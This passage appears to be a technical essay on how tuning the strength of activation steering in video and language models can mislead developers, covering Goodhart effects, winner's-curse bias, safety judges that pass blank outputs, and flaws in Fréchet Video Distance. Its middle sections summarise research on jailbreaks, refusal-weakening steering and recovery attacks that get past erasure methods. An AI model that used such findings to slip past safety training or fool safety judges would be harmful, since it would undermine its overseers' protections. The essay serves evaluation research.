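Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches conditions unlike those in which the measure was reliable. An example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. This is the main danger in raising a steering strength. In ordinary videos, a frame with no detectable nudity usually shows something harmless, but at a high enough strength it may show nothing. The number of settings tested makes little difference, since the problem can arise in a sweep of two if one is extreme. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that extremal Goodhart is harder to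 anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change in behaviour can be sudden.

The size of the errors also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error. Goodhart's law is weak when the error follows a normal distribution, but when very large errors are common enough, higher scores go with lower true values among the top-scoring cases. A collapsed video has a very large error because it gets a perfect safety score but has no value.

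Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, and steering is one. If the direction for nudity is also tied to sharpness, steering along it might blur the picture until the detector misses nudity that is still there. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for language models. If longer answers tend to be better, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and optimising for its score then produces longer answers that are no better. In that paper's experiments, causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart, so it may be impossible to tell from a curve of scores which is happening, and someone has to look at the outputs.

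Adversarial Goodhart needs a second agent with different goals. It doesn't apply to the sweep, because a strength setting has no goals and a fixed video model doesn't change its behaviour in response to the test. It can appear after release, when people write disguised prompts to get past the steering.

Adding a quality score doesn't by itself prevent extremal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss a single measure for simplicity but note that several measures together behave similarly. A limit on lost quality prevents extremal Goodhart only if the quality score reflects the damage that appears at extreme intervention strengths.

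### Why the chosen setting looks better than it is

The effect of noise is the easiest to calculate. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) mentions classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. Even if the bidders' guesses are right on average, the winner is usually someone who guessed too high.

Picking the highest-scoring of several settings also overstates safety. Suppose ten settings all have a true safety rate of 90%, and the developer tests each on its own 500 prompts. The standard error of each score is about 1.3 points. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, so the winning setting will score about 92% on average in the test but 90% on fresh prompts.

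Real differences between settings reduce the effect. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overstatement:

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ depends on the number of candidates and is 1.54 for ten. With ten candidates and a σ of 2 points, the overstatement is 0.3 points if h² is 0.9 and about 2.5 points if h² is 0.2. A coarse sweep from no effect to collapse is close to the 0.9 case because its settings differ greatly. A fine search among similar strengths, or a grid of many layers and strengths, can be closer to the 0.2 case.

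Quality limits create a similar bias. When a setting whose true quality is one standard error below the limit passes by chance, its measured quality is on average about 1.5 standard errors too high. A rule that maximises safety within a quality limit can therefore select a setting whose safety and quality scores are both too high.

Testing every setting on the same prompts makes the winner's score much less inflated. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, compared eight configurations of one language model on the question set MMLU-Pro. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score was on average 3.09 points above the true accuracy of the best configuration. When each answered its own 8 questions, the excess was 18.87 points. Part of the improvement comes from asking each configuration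 eight times as many questions. The rest comes from sharing the questions, because an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together and leaves their order mostly intact. Although the winner's score was still too high with shared questions, the selected configuration was on average only 0.44 points less accurate than the best one.

The bias can also be small without steps to reduce it. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured it in automated searches for machine-learning models on 58 datasets, by comparing the best test score with the test score of the model that would have been selected using separate validation data. The difference was 0.11 accuracy points with two candidates and 0.27 with 80. The direction of the bias is more consistent than its size; *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that reporting the winner's own score was too optimistic in all four combinations of benchmark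 and tuning method it tested.

Steering papers differ in whether they guard against choosing a strength because of a lucky score. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) tries six strengths and reports the best average. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) divides 16 text openings into five groups, chooses among 14 strengths using four of the groups, scores the choice on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been the test group. Scoring on a separate group removes the advantage of a lucky score, but it can't correct a faulty judge, because a detector that passes blank frames during selection will also pass them on fresh prompts.

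## What safety scores miss in ruined outputs and adversarial prompts

A safety rate depends on the judge and the prompts as well as the model. A judge that checks every frame will flag more videos than one that checks a few, and some judges pass a blank video because it shows nothing harmful. A model that refuses plain requests for harmful material may still answer disguised ones.

### From frames to a safety rate

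The simplest video judges are image detectors that process one frame at a time. NudeNet, for example, gives a confidence score for each kind of exposed body part. Liao and colleagues count a frame as nude if the score for any of four kinds exceeds 0.6, and a video as nude if it has at least one such frame. For objects and artistic styles, their main measure is the share of frames in which the target appears.

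On the same videos, the share of videos with a flagged frame is never lower than the share of frames flagged, and it is much higher when the unwanted content appears only briefly. In the invented sweep, the unsafe rates at strengths 0 to 4 were 50%, 32%, 18%, 7% and 0%. Suppose these rates count videos with at least one flagged frame, and the shares of frames flagged are 40%, 16%, 4%, 1% and 0%. A developer who wants the weakest strength with an unsafe rate of 5% or less would choose strength 4 when counting videos and strength 2 when counting frames. The steered video wins the quality comparison 41% of the time at strength 2 and 8% at strength 4.

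The any-frame rule makes sense because one nude frame is reason enough to withhold a video, but each extra frame checked adds another chance of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless frames and its errors are independent, it will flag about 4% of harmless videos when it checks four frames of each and about 16% when it checks 17. Errors on neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so the real figures would be lower. But some false alarms would remain at any intervention strength that leaves the videos intact, and a developer who keeps raising the strength to remove them will damage videos without making them safer.

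Raising the detector's threshold also lowers the measured unsafe rate at every strength, so a weaker intervention meets the target. But a higher threshold can hide a failure. If steering blurs a nude figure and the detector's confidence falls from 0.75 to 0.55, the frame fails at a threshold of 0.5 but passes at 0.6, even though the nudity is still visible.

Liao and colleagues report both per-frame and per-video rates for erasing objects from the video model CogVideoX-2B. VideoEraser, a rival method, left the object in 9.0% of frames but in at least one frame of 59% of videos. Negative prompting, which tells the model what to avoid, left it in 36.6% of frames and 53% of videos. VideoEraser therefore looks far better by frames and slightly worse by videos. However, the unedited model shows the object in 83.8% of frames but only 73% of videos, which is impossible on a single set of videos.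 The two rates must come from different videos or settings, which could account for some of the reversal.

Other judges score several frames together. Kundu and colleagues trained a classifier that takes eight evenly spaced frames and scores the video for 12 kinds of unsafe content and a separate "safe" class. Some of their videos have 57 frames, so the classifier receives about one frame in seven, and a flash of six frames can fall between two samples.

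### Blank videos that count as safe

A higher safety rate is useful only if the newly safe videos are still worth watching. When Kundu and colleagues steered the middle layers, safety improved and quality stayed near the unsteered level. Steering the late layers produced a perfect safety rate, but it did so because the videos collapsed.

Whether a blank video counts as safe depends on the judge. NudeNet passes one by default, but other judges may not. When Liao and colleagues test the erasure of artistic styles, they ask GPT-4o which of five painters a video most resembles. GPT-4o has to name one even if the frame is blank, so if it guessed at random, a fifth of blank frames would count as failures. Kundu and colleagues trained their classifier to recognize safe videos from labelled examples. A blank video may resemble none of those examples, so the classifier could label it safe or unsafe.

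The rival method that adds a direction to the noisy video itself collapses at high strengths, but its published safety rate of only 0.49 comes from strength 10, below the point of full collapse. That rate therefore doesn't show whether this classifier rejects blank videos.

At strength 10, the low win rate for visual quality suggests that many of the videos were badly damaged. If the classifier passed every ruined video, the safety rate should have risen above the unsteered model's 0.52, but it did not. On a second set of prompts, written to get past safety measures, quality fell by a similar amount and the safety rate rose from 0.42 to 0.50. Both results would fit a classifier that passes about half of the badly damaged videos, whatever the prompt. A small real effect of steering on the second set would also explain them. Kundu and colleagues publish no safety rate for strengths of 25 and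 above, but running the classifier on some blank and noisy videos would show how often it passes ruined ones.

An empty result can also count as safe. Kundu and colleagues compare REINS with a filter that blocks suspicious prompts, and they score every blocked prompt as safe. The filter raises the safety rate from 0.52 to 0.67, but its win rate for visual quality is 38.5%, which they attribute to the blocked outputs. Counting a block as safe is reasonable because the user gets no harmful video, but readers can't tell from the safety rate alone whether a filter blocked half the prompts or a steering method replaced half the videos with harmless ones.

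### What a second classifier can rule out

Kundu and colleagues used the same classifier to label the videos from which they found the safe direction and to score the steered videos. Steering could therefore raise the safety score through quirks of the classifier without making the videos safer. To check this, they trained a second classifier on a different dataset. The same middle layers worked best under both classifiers, and both showed unsafe videos becoming safe after steering.

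This makes it unlikely that REINS works only by exploiting the labels of one dataset, but it doesn't rule out errors that the two classifiers share. Both have the same design and use the same frozen image model, SigLIP, to turn each frame into numbers. If SigLIP discards a detail, neither classifier can use it.

The check does not help detect collapse. Kundu and colleagues report that both classifiers show the same pattern across layers and that late-layer steering collapses the videos, so agreement between the classifiers is not evidence that a video shows anything. A person looking at the videos, or a judge trained to recognise blank and noisy frames, would be a more independent check.

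### Incoherent text

With language models, ruined output can push the safety score in either direction. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) counts an answer to a harmful request as compliance if it contains no refusal phrase such as "I am sorry", so a string of repeated words counts as compliance. The paper also uses Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, which would probably classify the same string as safe.

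| Type of judge | What counts as unsafe | Blank or incoherent output |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity detector | An exposed body part scored above the threshold | Safe |
| Classifier with a learned "safe" class | A low score for that class | Depends on its training |
| Refusal detector | An answer without a refusal phrase | Unsafe |
| Harmful-content classifier | An answer with harmful content | Usually safe |
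| Judge with a label for incoherence | An answer labelled as a successful attack | Not unsafe, but can be reported separately |
| Judge of useful help | An answer that helps with the harmful request | Close to safe |

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports an experiment that used steering to weaken the refusals of two language models. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as full compliance, partial compliance or refusal, with no label for incoherence. With one steering vector on a Qwen model, 2% of the answers were full compliance and 40% were partial compliance that the paper describes as incoherent. The attack's success rate is therefore 2% if only full compliance counts and 42% if partial compliance counts too.

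Researchers recognised this problem before most of the work on steering video models. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) examined jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. It found that the automatic judges of the time rated jailbreaks as much more effective than humans did. The paper attributes this to jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training but also tend to make the model less capable, so it agrees to help and then gives poor help. The paper's judge, StrongREJECT, scores how much useful information an answer gives about the forbidden request, which depends on both the model's willingness to help and its ability to do so.

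*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that the choice of judge can still change the conclusion about whether an attack works, and that false positives count failed or inadequate answers as successful attacks. StrongREJECT did well on both of the paper's datasets, but the judges had more trouble with the one that left out refusals and concentrated on ambiguous answers. This is a concern when tuning the strength of an intervention, because strong steering is likely to produce many ambiguous answers.

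A judge that counts an attack as successful only if the response gives useful help avoids overstating attack success, but a developer can still misread its scores. If steering makes a model incoherent, its attack success rate falls, and the developer may conclude that the model has become safer. It is safer only in the narrow sense that it can't help with harmful requests, because it can no longer help with any request.

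### Harder prompts for video models

The choice of prompts can matter as much as the choice of judge. Liao and colleagues tested their erasure method, CleanVideo, on CogVideoX-2B with ordinary sexual prompts, prompts that disguise the request, and two attacks that try to recover the erased content. Both attacks used the model's internals but left the erasure module in place.

| Test | Unsafe rate, unedited model | Unsafe rate, CleanVideo | Reduction |
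|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sexual prompts | 20.3% | 1.7% | 92% |
| Disguised prompts | 32.7% | 3.5% | 89% |
| First recovery attack | 47% | 22% | 53% |
| Second recovery attack | 61% | 28% | 54% |

CleanVideo is nearly as effective on the disguised prompts as on the ordinary ones, but it removes only about half of the unsafe videos under the recovery attacks. Liao and colleagues ran the attacks on 100 prompts for which the unedited model produced a lot of nudity, so the choice of prompts may explain some of the difference. CleanVideo still did better than the four rival methods under both attacks.

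REINS improved safety more on adversarial prompts than on ordinary ones. Kundu and colleagues found a direction using ordinary risky prompts and applied it unchanged to 500 adversarial prompts from a public collection. The safety rate rose from 0.42 to 0.79, compared with a rise from 0.52 to 0.72 on ordinary prompts. The researchers argue that an attacker can disguise the wording of a prompt but doesn't control the activations that REINS changes. However, the adversarial prompts already existed, so they weren't adapted to the steered model, and an attacker who can keep trying new prompts would be a harder test.

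The prompt filter helps slightly more under the same attack than on ordinary prompts, although Kundu and colleagues also say that its safety rate collapses. The rate falls from 0.67 to 0.61 with the filter and from 0.52 to 0.42 without it, so the filter adds 0.15 on ordinary prompts and 0.19 on adversarial ones. The filter's score is lower under attack because the prompts are harder.

### Three kinds of specificity

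Goyal and Daumé offer a way to organise such checks. They call a steering method specific if it changes the intended behaviour and leaves everything else alone, and they distinguish three kinds of specificity:

- **General specificity** means that the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities.
- **Control specificity** means that closely related behaviour stays the same. If the aim is fewer refusals of harmless requests, the model should still refuse harmful ones.
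- **Robust specificity** means that this related behaviour also survives a change in the prompts, such as an attack.

Goyal and Daumé's main case is overrefusal, where a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to help someone make a realistic prop knife for a play. They used five steering methods to reduce overrefusal in four language models. The methods ranged from a simple difference between average activations to vectors trained directly on example answers. In the main experiment, every method also included a way to preserve refusals of harmful requests, such as training examples in which the model refuses them.

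They tested strengths of 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and chose the strength and the place to intervene by maximising

compliance with harmless but suspicious requests − compliance with harmful requests

This rule avoids some of the failures of other rules. If steering makes a model refuse everything, the difference is 0 because both compliance rates are 0. The difference is also 0 if steering makes the model produce nonsense, because the refusal detector counts every answer as compliance and both rates are 1. But the formula uses only plain harmful requests, so the rule can't detect whether steering has made the model less resistant to adversarial prompts.

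For the final test, Goyal and Daumé combined 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreak prompts. The table gives the share of answers that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe, with the range across the five methods.

| Model | Plain requests, unsteered | Plain requests, steered | Under attack, unsteered | Under attack, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.97 | 0.87 to 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
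| Qwen 7B | 0.88 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.55 |
| Llama 3B | 0.95 | 0.87 to 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.77 to 0.84 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.44 to 0.50 |

Safety under attack fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. Safety on plain requests changed little in most of them, but dropped by 7 to 10 points in four. The Gemma model is the clearest case. All five methods made it slightly safer on plain requests and left its general abilities unharmed, but they also made it easier to attack. Goyal and Daumé report that Llama 8B lost 35% to 55% of its robustness. These percentages are shares of its original score of 0.55, so the absolute loss is 19 to 30 points.

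Incoherent answers are unlikely to explain these losses, since a harmful-content classifier would usually count them as safe. But Llama Guard 2 doesn't measure how useful a harmful answer is, so the real increase in harmful help could be smaller than the table suggests. StrongREJECT found this kind of overestimate with other judges.

Goyal and Daumé found a likely cause in the activations. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request as a harmless one, and in the Qwen model the activations for disguised requests lay close to those for harmless ones. Steering that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore makes it more willing to answer disguised ones. Tuning the strength on known jailbreaks might help, but they warn that the tuned strength may not work against new attacks. They report that steering to reduce answers unfaithful to the source material also failed to preserve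 robustness.

This evidence shows that a safety score on plain prompts can miss a large loss of safety on other prompts, even when that score was used to choose the strength. It doesn't show that REINS or CleanVideo makes a video model easier to attack, because it comes from steering that deliberately reduces refusals, while video safety steering tries to suppress harmful output.

### Steering with no connection to safety

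Even steering for an unrelated purpose can weaken refusals. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered models as a developer might to make them more useful. They built one steering vector from harmless instructions to make models more compliant, and another to make them answer in JSON, a structured data format. The attacker in their experiments could send prompts but could not control the steering.

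Both vectors had their intended effects, but they also made the models less safe. Compliance steering cut Llama-3-8B's refusals on 100 harmless requests from 2% to 0%, but raised the attack success rate on 400 undisguised harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. For every hundred requests of each kind, the model answered two more harmless ones and about 36 more harmful ones. JSON steering raised the share of Llama-2-7B's outputs that were valid JSON from 61% to 74%, but also raised the attack success rate on undisguised harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%.

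These models already fail what Goyal and Daumé call the control check, so a developer could catch the problem with ordinary harmful prompts. But a developer who measured only refusals of harmless requests, or only valid JSON, would see an improvement. Xiong and colleagues also ran an automated attack that rewrites harmful requests. It succeeded on Llama-2-7B 77% of the time without steering, 95% with compliance steering and about 89% with JSON steering. Two other attacks also worked better after steering, but these tests used only 50 requests, so one of the reported rises, from 10% to 14%, is just two extra successes.

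Xiong and colleagues trace much of the effect to the first few words of an answer. A model usually refuses after opening with an apology and answers after opening with "Sure" or an opening bracket. They compared the probabilities that the steered and unsteered models assign to each successive word and found the largest differences at the start. This would explain why a formatting instruction can affect safety, since an answer that has to begin with a bracket can't begin with an apology.

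In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of behaviours, including sycophancy, openness and claims of self-awareness. They steered six language models at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured attack success with plain requests and two simple attacks. Steering raised attack success by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the behaviour and the model. With plain requests, the change was usually less than 15 points.

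Vectors that reduce attack success, here by up to 50 points, can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In the Qwen models, one such vector sharply increased these false refusals, while a vector that made attacks easier reduced them. The judge in this study could also label an answer incomprehensible. Such answers don't count as successful attacks, so they could account for part of a fall in attack success.

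Most of the variation could be predicted from how the steering vectors aligned with a direction in activation space that earlier research had associated with refusal. In five of the six models, vectors pointing away from this direction raised attack success and those pointing towards it lowered it, with correlations of −0.92 to −0.95 under one attack. The smallest model showed no such relationship. But when Li, Fastowski and colleagues removed the refusal component from the steering vectors, the average change in attack success shrank by only 11% to 25%.

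### Separating the safety cost from the steering

Li and Kasneci (2026) argue in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* that most of this damage is avoidable. Their method, CAST, removes a different direction from the steering vector.

CAST applies the same projection as safety steering with λ = 1, but to the steering vector instead of the model's activations, and then rescales the result to the vector's original length. It searches for r, the direction to remove, instead of assuming that r is the known refusal direction. The search selects the r that best restores refusals of harmful requests, within limits on false refusals and on changes to the steering's intended effect.

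Li and Kasneci tested three models and three behaviours with plain requests and six kinds of attack. The table gives average attack success at a strength of 1.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Refusal direction removed | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

CAST brought attack success below the unsteered level in both Qwen models and close to it in the Llama model. It also worked against three attacks that were not used in the search for r. It preserved the intended effect of the steering in most cases, though Qwen 14B kept only about 75% of the effect under positive steering. False refusals hardly changed on ordinary requests, but on harmless requests that sound dangerous they were up to about four points higher than with the original vector.

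A sweep on plain prompts can also be badly misleading. In the detailed results for Qwen 14B, the original vectors at strengths 0.5, 1 and 1.5 raised the success rate of plain harmful requests by 0.6, 1.4 and 5.2 points over the unsteered model. Under one automated attack, the increases were 10.2, 36.7 and 47.7 points. A developer who allowed a rise of two points on plain requests would have accepted strength 1. With CAST, attack success rose at most 4.6 points above the unsteered level across all tested models, strengths and attacks.

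The two limits on CAST's search are essential. Li and Kasneci removed them in an experiment with Llama 8B. With both limits, attack success was 1.57 points above the unsteered level and false refusals were 1.8 points below it. Without them, attack success fell to 0.7 points below the unsteered level, the best result of any version, but false refusals rose by 50 points. A developer who looked only at attack success would have chosen the version that refused about half of harmless requests. That choice is the text counterpart of choosing a late layer in REINS.

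Researchers still have to choose the limits, however. Li and Kasneci allow no increase in false refusals, and they choose by experiment how far the steering effect may change, taking the smallest tolerance that brings safety back close to the unsteered level. Their main tests also cover only corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, which have little to do with answering or refusing requests. Steering against overrefusal is a harder case because it is meant to reduce refusals, so removing whatever weakens refusals of disguised requests might also remove much of the benefit.

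## What Fréchet Video Distance measures

A quality score is needed to detect damage that a safety score doesn't measure. For video models, that score is often Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), the distance between a set of generated videos and a set of real ones.

### From a set of videos to one number

The calculation starts with I3D, a neural network trained to recognise human actions using Kinetics-400, a collection of YouTube clips sorted into 400 kinds of action, such as playing the saxophone. Given a video, I3D produces 400 numbers, one score per action. These scores are the video's features, and the rest of the calculation uses only them. Before running I3D, the developer has to shrink each video to a small square, typically 224 by 224 pixels, which removes some fine detail.

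The next step is to summarise each set of videos. The developer averages the features over the set, which gives a mean μ of 400 numbers, and computes a covariance matrix Σ, a 400-by-400 table of how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. FVD is then

FVD = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

The subscript r marks the reference set and g the generated set. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the power ½ is a matrix square root. The first term grows as the averages of the two sets move apart, and the second grows as the sets differ more in how they vary.

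Each set of videos forms a cloud of points in feature space. The Fréchet distance is the smallest average squared distance the points of one cloud would have to move to form the other. This minimum is hard to compute for clouds of arbitrary shape, but it has an exact formula if both are Gaussian, meaning bell-shaped in every direction, so FVD treats both sets as Gaussian.

FID, the image version, uses the same formula with 2,048 features from Inception, an image classifier. Researchers sometimes compute FID on a video's individual frames, but it can't measure flicker because Inception processes each frame separately.

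### The formula with one feature

With a single feature, the covariance matrix is just the variance σ², and the second term becomes σr² + σg² − 2σrσg. The whole formula reduces to

(μr − μg)² + (σr − σg)²

Suppose the real videos have a mean of 0 and a spread σ of 1 on this feature.

| Videos | Mean | Spread | Distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 |
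| Steered model A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29 |
| Steered model B | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 |

Model A scores much better than the unsteered model, but its videos are no closer to the real ones on average, and they vary less than both the unsteered model's videos and the real ones. The distance fell only because model A's spread of 0.8 is nearer to the real videos' spread of 1 than the unsteered model's 1.4 is.

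In model B, the average moved further from that of the real videos while the spread moved closer to theirs. These changes nearly cancelled, so the distance hardly changed. A developer who saw only the distances would conclude that model A was an improvement and that model B had left the videos unchanged.

Any model whose mean and spread lie on a circle of radius 0.64 around (0, 1) scores the same 0.41. With 400 features, the score depends on 400 means and 80,200 separate covariance entries, so changes can offset each other in far more ways.

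### Why researchers adopted it

Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues (2018) introduced FVD in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* to measure visual quality, coherence over time and variety together. The usual scores at the time, PSNR and SSIM, compare each generated frame with the matching frame of a real video. They ignore the order of the frames, and they can't be used when a model generates a new scene, because no matching video exists.

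To test Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), the researchers damaged real videos in eight ways. Some affected single frames, such as blur or a black rectangle, and others affected the sequence, such as swapping frames or cutting to another video. FVD responded to both kinds of damage. The researchers also trained more than 3,000 versions of four video models on clips of a robot arm and asked people which of two videos looked better. FVD matched the raters' choices 74.9% of the time among models with indistinguishable SSIM scores, and 81.0% of the time among models with indistinguishable PSNR scores.

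In the same study, two raters gave the same verdict on 79.3% of pairs from models with equal FVD. People may have seen differences that FVD missed, though the figure may also include pairs that both raters called indistinguishable. When two models were less than 50 FVD points apart, FVD's agreement with people was close to chance. In the invented sweep, a 10% limit on FVD allows a rise of 16 points, so by this standard the limit would accept or reject settings based on differences that are weak evidence of which videos look better. But the 50-point figure comes from low-resolution robot videos made by 2018 models, and the threshold could be quite different for current models.

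### Content bias

Generated videos rarely contain swapped frames or sudden cuts to another clip. They are more likely to have shimmering textures or objects that change shape. *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2024) presents a test closer to these faults.

In one experiment, real videos were damaged in two ways. In the first version, every frame of a video got the same distortion, so the picture stayed steady. In the second, the distortion changed at random from frame to frame, so the video also flickered. FID computed on individual frames differed by about 1% or less between the two versions, which confirms that the frames were equally damaged. Any further rise in FVD in the second version must therefore come from the flicker.

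The table gives results for two of the six datasets, FaceForensics (talking faces) and Sky Time-lapse. The last column shows the same calculation with features from VideoMAE-v2, a network trained to fill in hidden patches of video and then tuned on clips of hand movements.

| Videos and distortion | FVD, steady | FVD, flickering | Rise | Rise with VideoMAE-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, motion blur | 354 | 367 | 3.6% | 259% |
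| Sky, motion blur | 211 | 286 | 35.7% | 473% |
| Faces, elastic warping | 589 | 892 | 51.3% | 488% |
| Sky, elastic warping | 149 | 333 | 123.5% | 641% |

Flicker raises FVD, and flicker from warping raises it a good deal. But the increase depends heavily on the subject and the kind of damage, and for blurred faces it is only 13 points. Ge and colleagues call FVD's tendency to weigh the look of single frames above motion "content bias".

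The percentages alone don't show how much FVD should have changed, because nobody measured how much worse the flicker made the videos for a viewer. The paper's opening example is better evidence. Mild warping that stayed the same in every frame gave an FVD of 317.10, while slightly milder warping that changed with every frame gave 310.52, a better score despite the obvious inconsistency.

Ge and colleagues attribute the bias to I3D's training on action labels. A network can recognise "playing saxophone" from the saxophone, so this training does little to make it represent how the musician moves. To test this, they compared two networks of similar size tuned on the same Kinetics videos. The one first trained to fill in missing patches was much more sensitive to flicker than the one trained only on labels.

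### Lowering FVD with frozen videos

Ge and colleagues then asked how far FVD can fall when the motion doesn't improve. They generated 16,384 videos from a model and froze each one by repeating its first frame 16 times. They used an optimisation procedure to find weights for the frozen videos that made the weighted FVD as low as possible, then drew 2,048 videos using those weights. None of these videos had any motion, so a fall in FVD could only come from the choice of still pictures.

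Across ten combinations of model and dataset, FVD fell by 32% to 55%. For DIGAN, an older video generator, the moving videos scored 157 on the sky dataset. Freezing them raised the score to 231, but choosing among the frozen ones lowered it to 116, a better score than the moving videos got. For TATS, another generator, the selected stills scored 126.3 on the sky dataset and the moving videos scored 125.6.

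This is a worst case. The other eight combinations didn't score below the moving videos, and a developer testing a few strengths isn't searching thousands of clips for the ones that lower FVD. Freezing by itself raised FVD by at least 47% in all ten combinations, so a sudden and complete loss of motion would normally show up in the score. The danger for steering is a mixed change, in which motion weakens while the frames become more like the reference frames.

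The choice of replacement network affects the result here too. Selection lowered the distance by 5% to 13% with the VideoMAE-v2 network tuned on hand movements, and by 14% to 61% with a version of the same network tuned on Kinetics labels.

Similar errors had already occurred unintentionally in ordinary research. Ge and colleagues rebuilt two versions of the generator StyleGAN-V and had each produce 128-frame videos. The version that fell into repeated patterns got a better (lower) score, 172.7, than the version that moved naturally, which scored 190.8. Computing the distance with VideoMAE-v2 features reversed the order, giving 332.8 for the natural version and 616.7 for the repetitive one.

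### Non-Gaussian features and small samples

Luo, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond FVD*, tested the assumption that features are Gaussian by applying three standard statistical tests to the I3D features of 48,501 clips from 11 datasets. Every test rejected the assumption for every dataset. With samples this large, a test will detect even a slight departure, so the result doesn't show how wrong FVD is. It does establish that two sets can share a mean and covariance, and so have an FVD of zero, while differing in other ways. For example, one set might have a small cluster of ruined videos where the other has a broad range of mediocre ones.

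In practice, FVD also depends on sample size. Two sets of videos from the same source will differ slightly by chance, and because FVD squares the differences, they add up instead of cancelling. If a feature has a standard deviation of 1, the squared difference between the averages of two sets of n videos is 2/n on average. For 400 such features, the total is 8 with 100 videos in each set and 0.4 with 2,000. The covariance term can't be negative either, so it raises FVD further.

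Unterthiner and colleagues knew this and advised comparing models only at the same sample size. That helps, but *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) cites earlier work on FID which found that the excess also depends on the model. The excess may therefore differ between a steered and an unsteered model even when both are tested on the same number of videos.

Luo and colleagues measured how many videos FVD needs to give a stable score. They computed the distance between the training and test halves of a dataset and looked for the sample size at which it stayed within 5% of its value at 5,000 videos. FVD needed 4,350 videos on one dataset and 4,700 on another. Both figures are so close to 5,000 that the score may still have been changing at that size. However, the distance between two halves of one dataset is small, so a 5% margin is strict, and a developer who only wants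 to detect a large change can use fewer videos.

Many evaluations use far fewer videos. *Entropy-Guided k-Guard Sampling for Long-Horizon Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026) reports FVD from 21 videos per method. A covariance matrix estimated from 21 points can describe variation in at most 20 of the 400 dimensions. Three of the methods compared in that paper scored 780, 800 and 806, and with so few videos those gaps may be due to chance. *ShadowDancer* (2026), which trains video models to follow actions, reports no FVD for its robot videos because there were too few for a stable estimate.

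Luo and colleagues propose a replacement, JEDi (JEPA Embedding Distance), that changes both the network and the distance. The features come from V-JEPA, a network trained to predict hidden parts of videos in an abstract form. The distance is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar videos are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. MMD doesn't assume that either set's distribution has a particular shape. JEDi's value stabilized with 700 and 800 videos on the two datasets.

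It also avoided an error that matters when choosing the strength of an intervention. The researchers blurred the test videos by an amount that varied from frame to frame.

| Blur | FVD | JEDi |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 0.41 |
| Low | 60.4 | 0.63 |
| Medium | 65.6 | 1.14 |
| High | 86.7 | 1.63 |

Light blur improved FVD, and medium blur left it close to its value without blur. JEDi rose with each increase in blur. A developer who used FVD to choose an amount of blur would pick "low" over "none".

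JEDi agreed with human judgement 34% better than FVD on average. The human study was small, with 24 videos from each of two datasets and 20 raters per comparison. It used real videos with artificial damage, so its results apply more to noise and warping than to the faults of current video generators. Most of the gain seems to come from the feature network. In 2018, Unterthiner and colleagues found that MMD with I3D features agreed with people slightly less often than FVD did. Luo and colleagues likewise conclude that the choice of features matters more than the choice of distance.

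### Splitting the distance by direction

Replacing FVD with another metric still gives a single score. Lee and Kim instead keep FVD and work out which parts of feature space contribute to the distance.

Their method returns to the picture of moving one cloud of points onto another. For Gaussian clouds there is a single best way to do this, which sends each reference point x to a partner T(x) in the generated cloud. The Fréchet distance is the average of the squared length of x − T(x). For any direction w of length 1, Lee and Kim define the directional Fréchet distance as the part of that movement along w:

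FD(w) = average of (w · (x − T(x)))²

For a full set of directions at right angles to one another, the directional distances add up exactly to the total.

A two-feature version of the earlier example shows why it is useful to split the score. One feature describes the look of the frames, the other describes flicker, and the two are uncorrelated in both sets. The unsteered model scores 0.41 on appearance, as before. Its flicker feature has the right spread, but the mean is off by 0.3, which adds 0.09 and brings the total to 0.50. Steering moves the appearance feature to (0.5, 0.8), which scores 0.29, but it also increases the error in the flicker mean to 0.45, which scores about 0.20. The total is now 0.49. FVD has improved slightly even though the flicker part has more than doubled, and the total alone doesn't show that increase.

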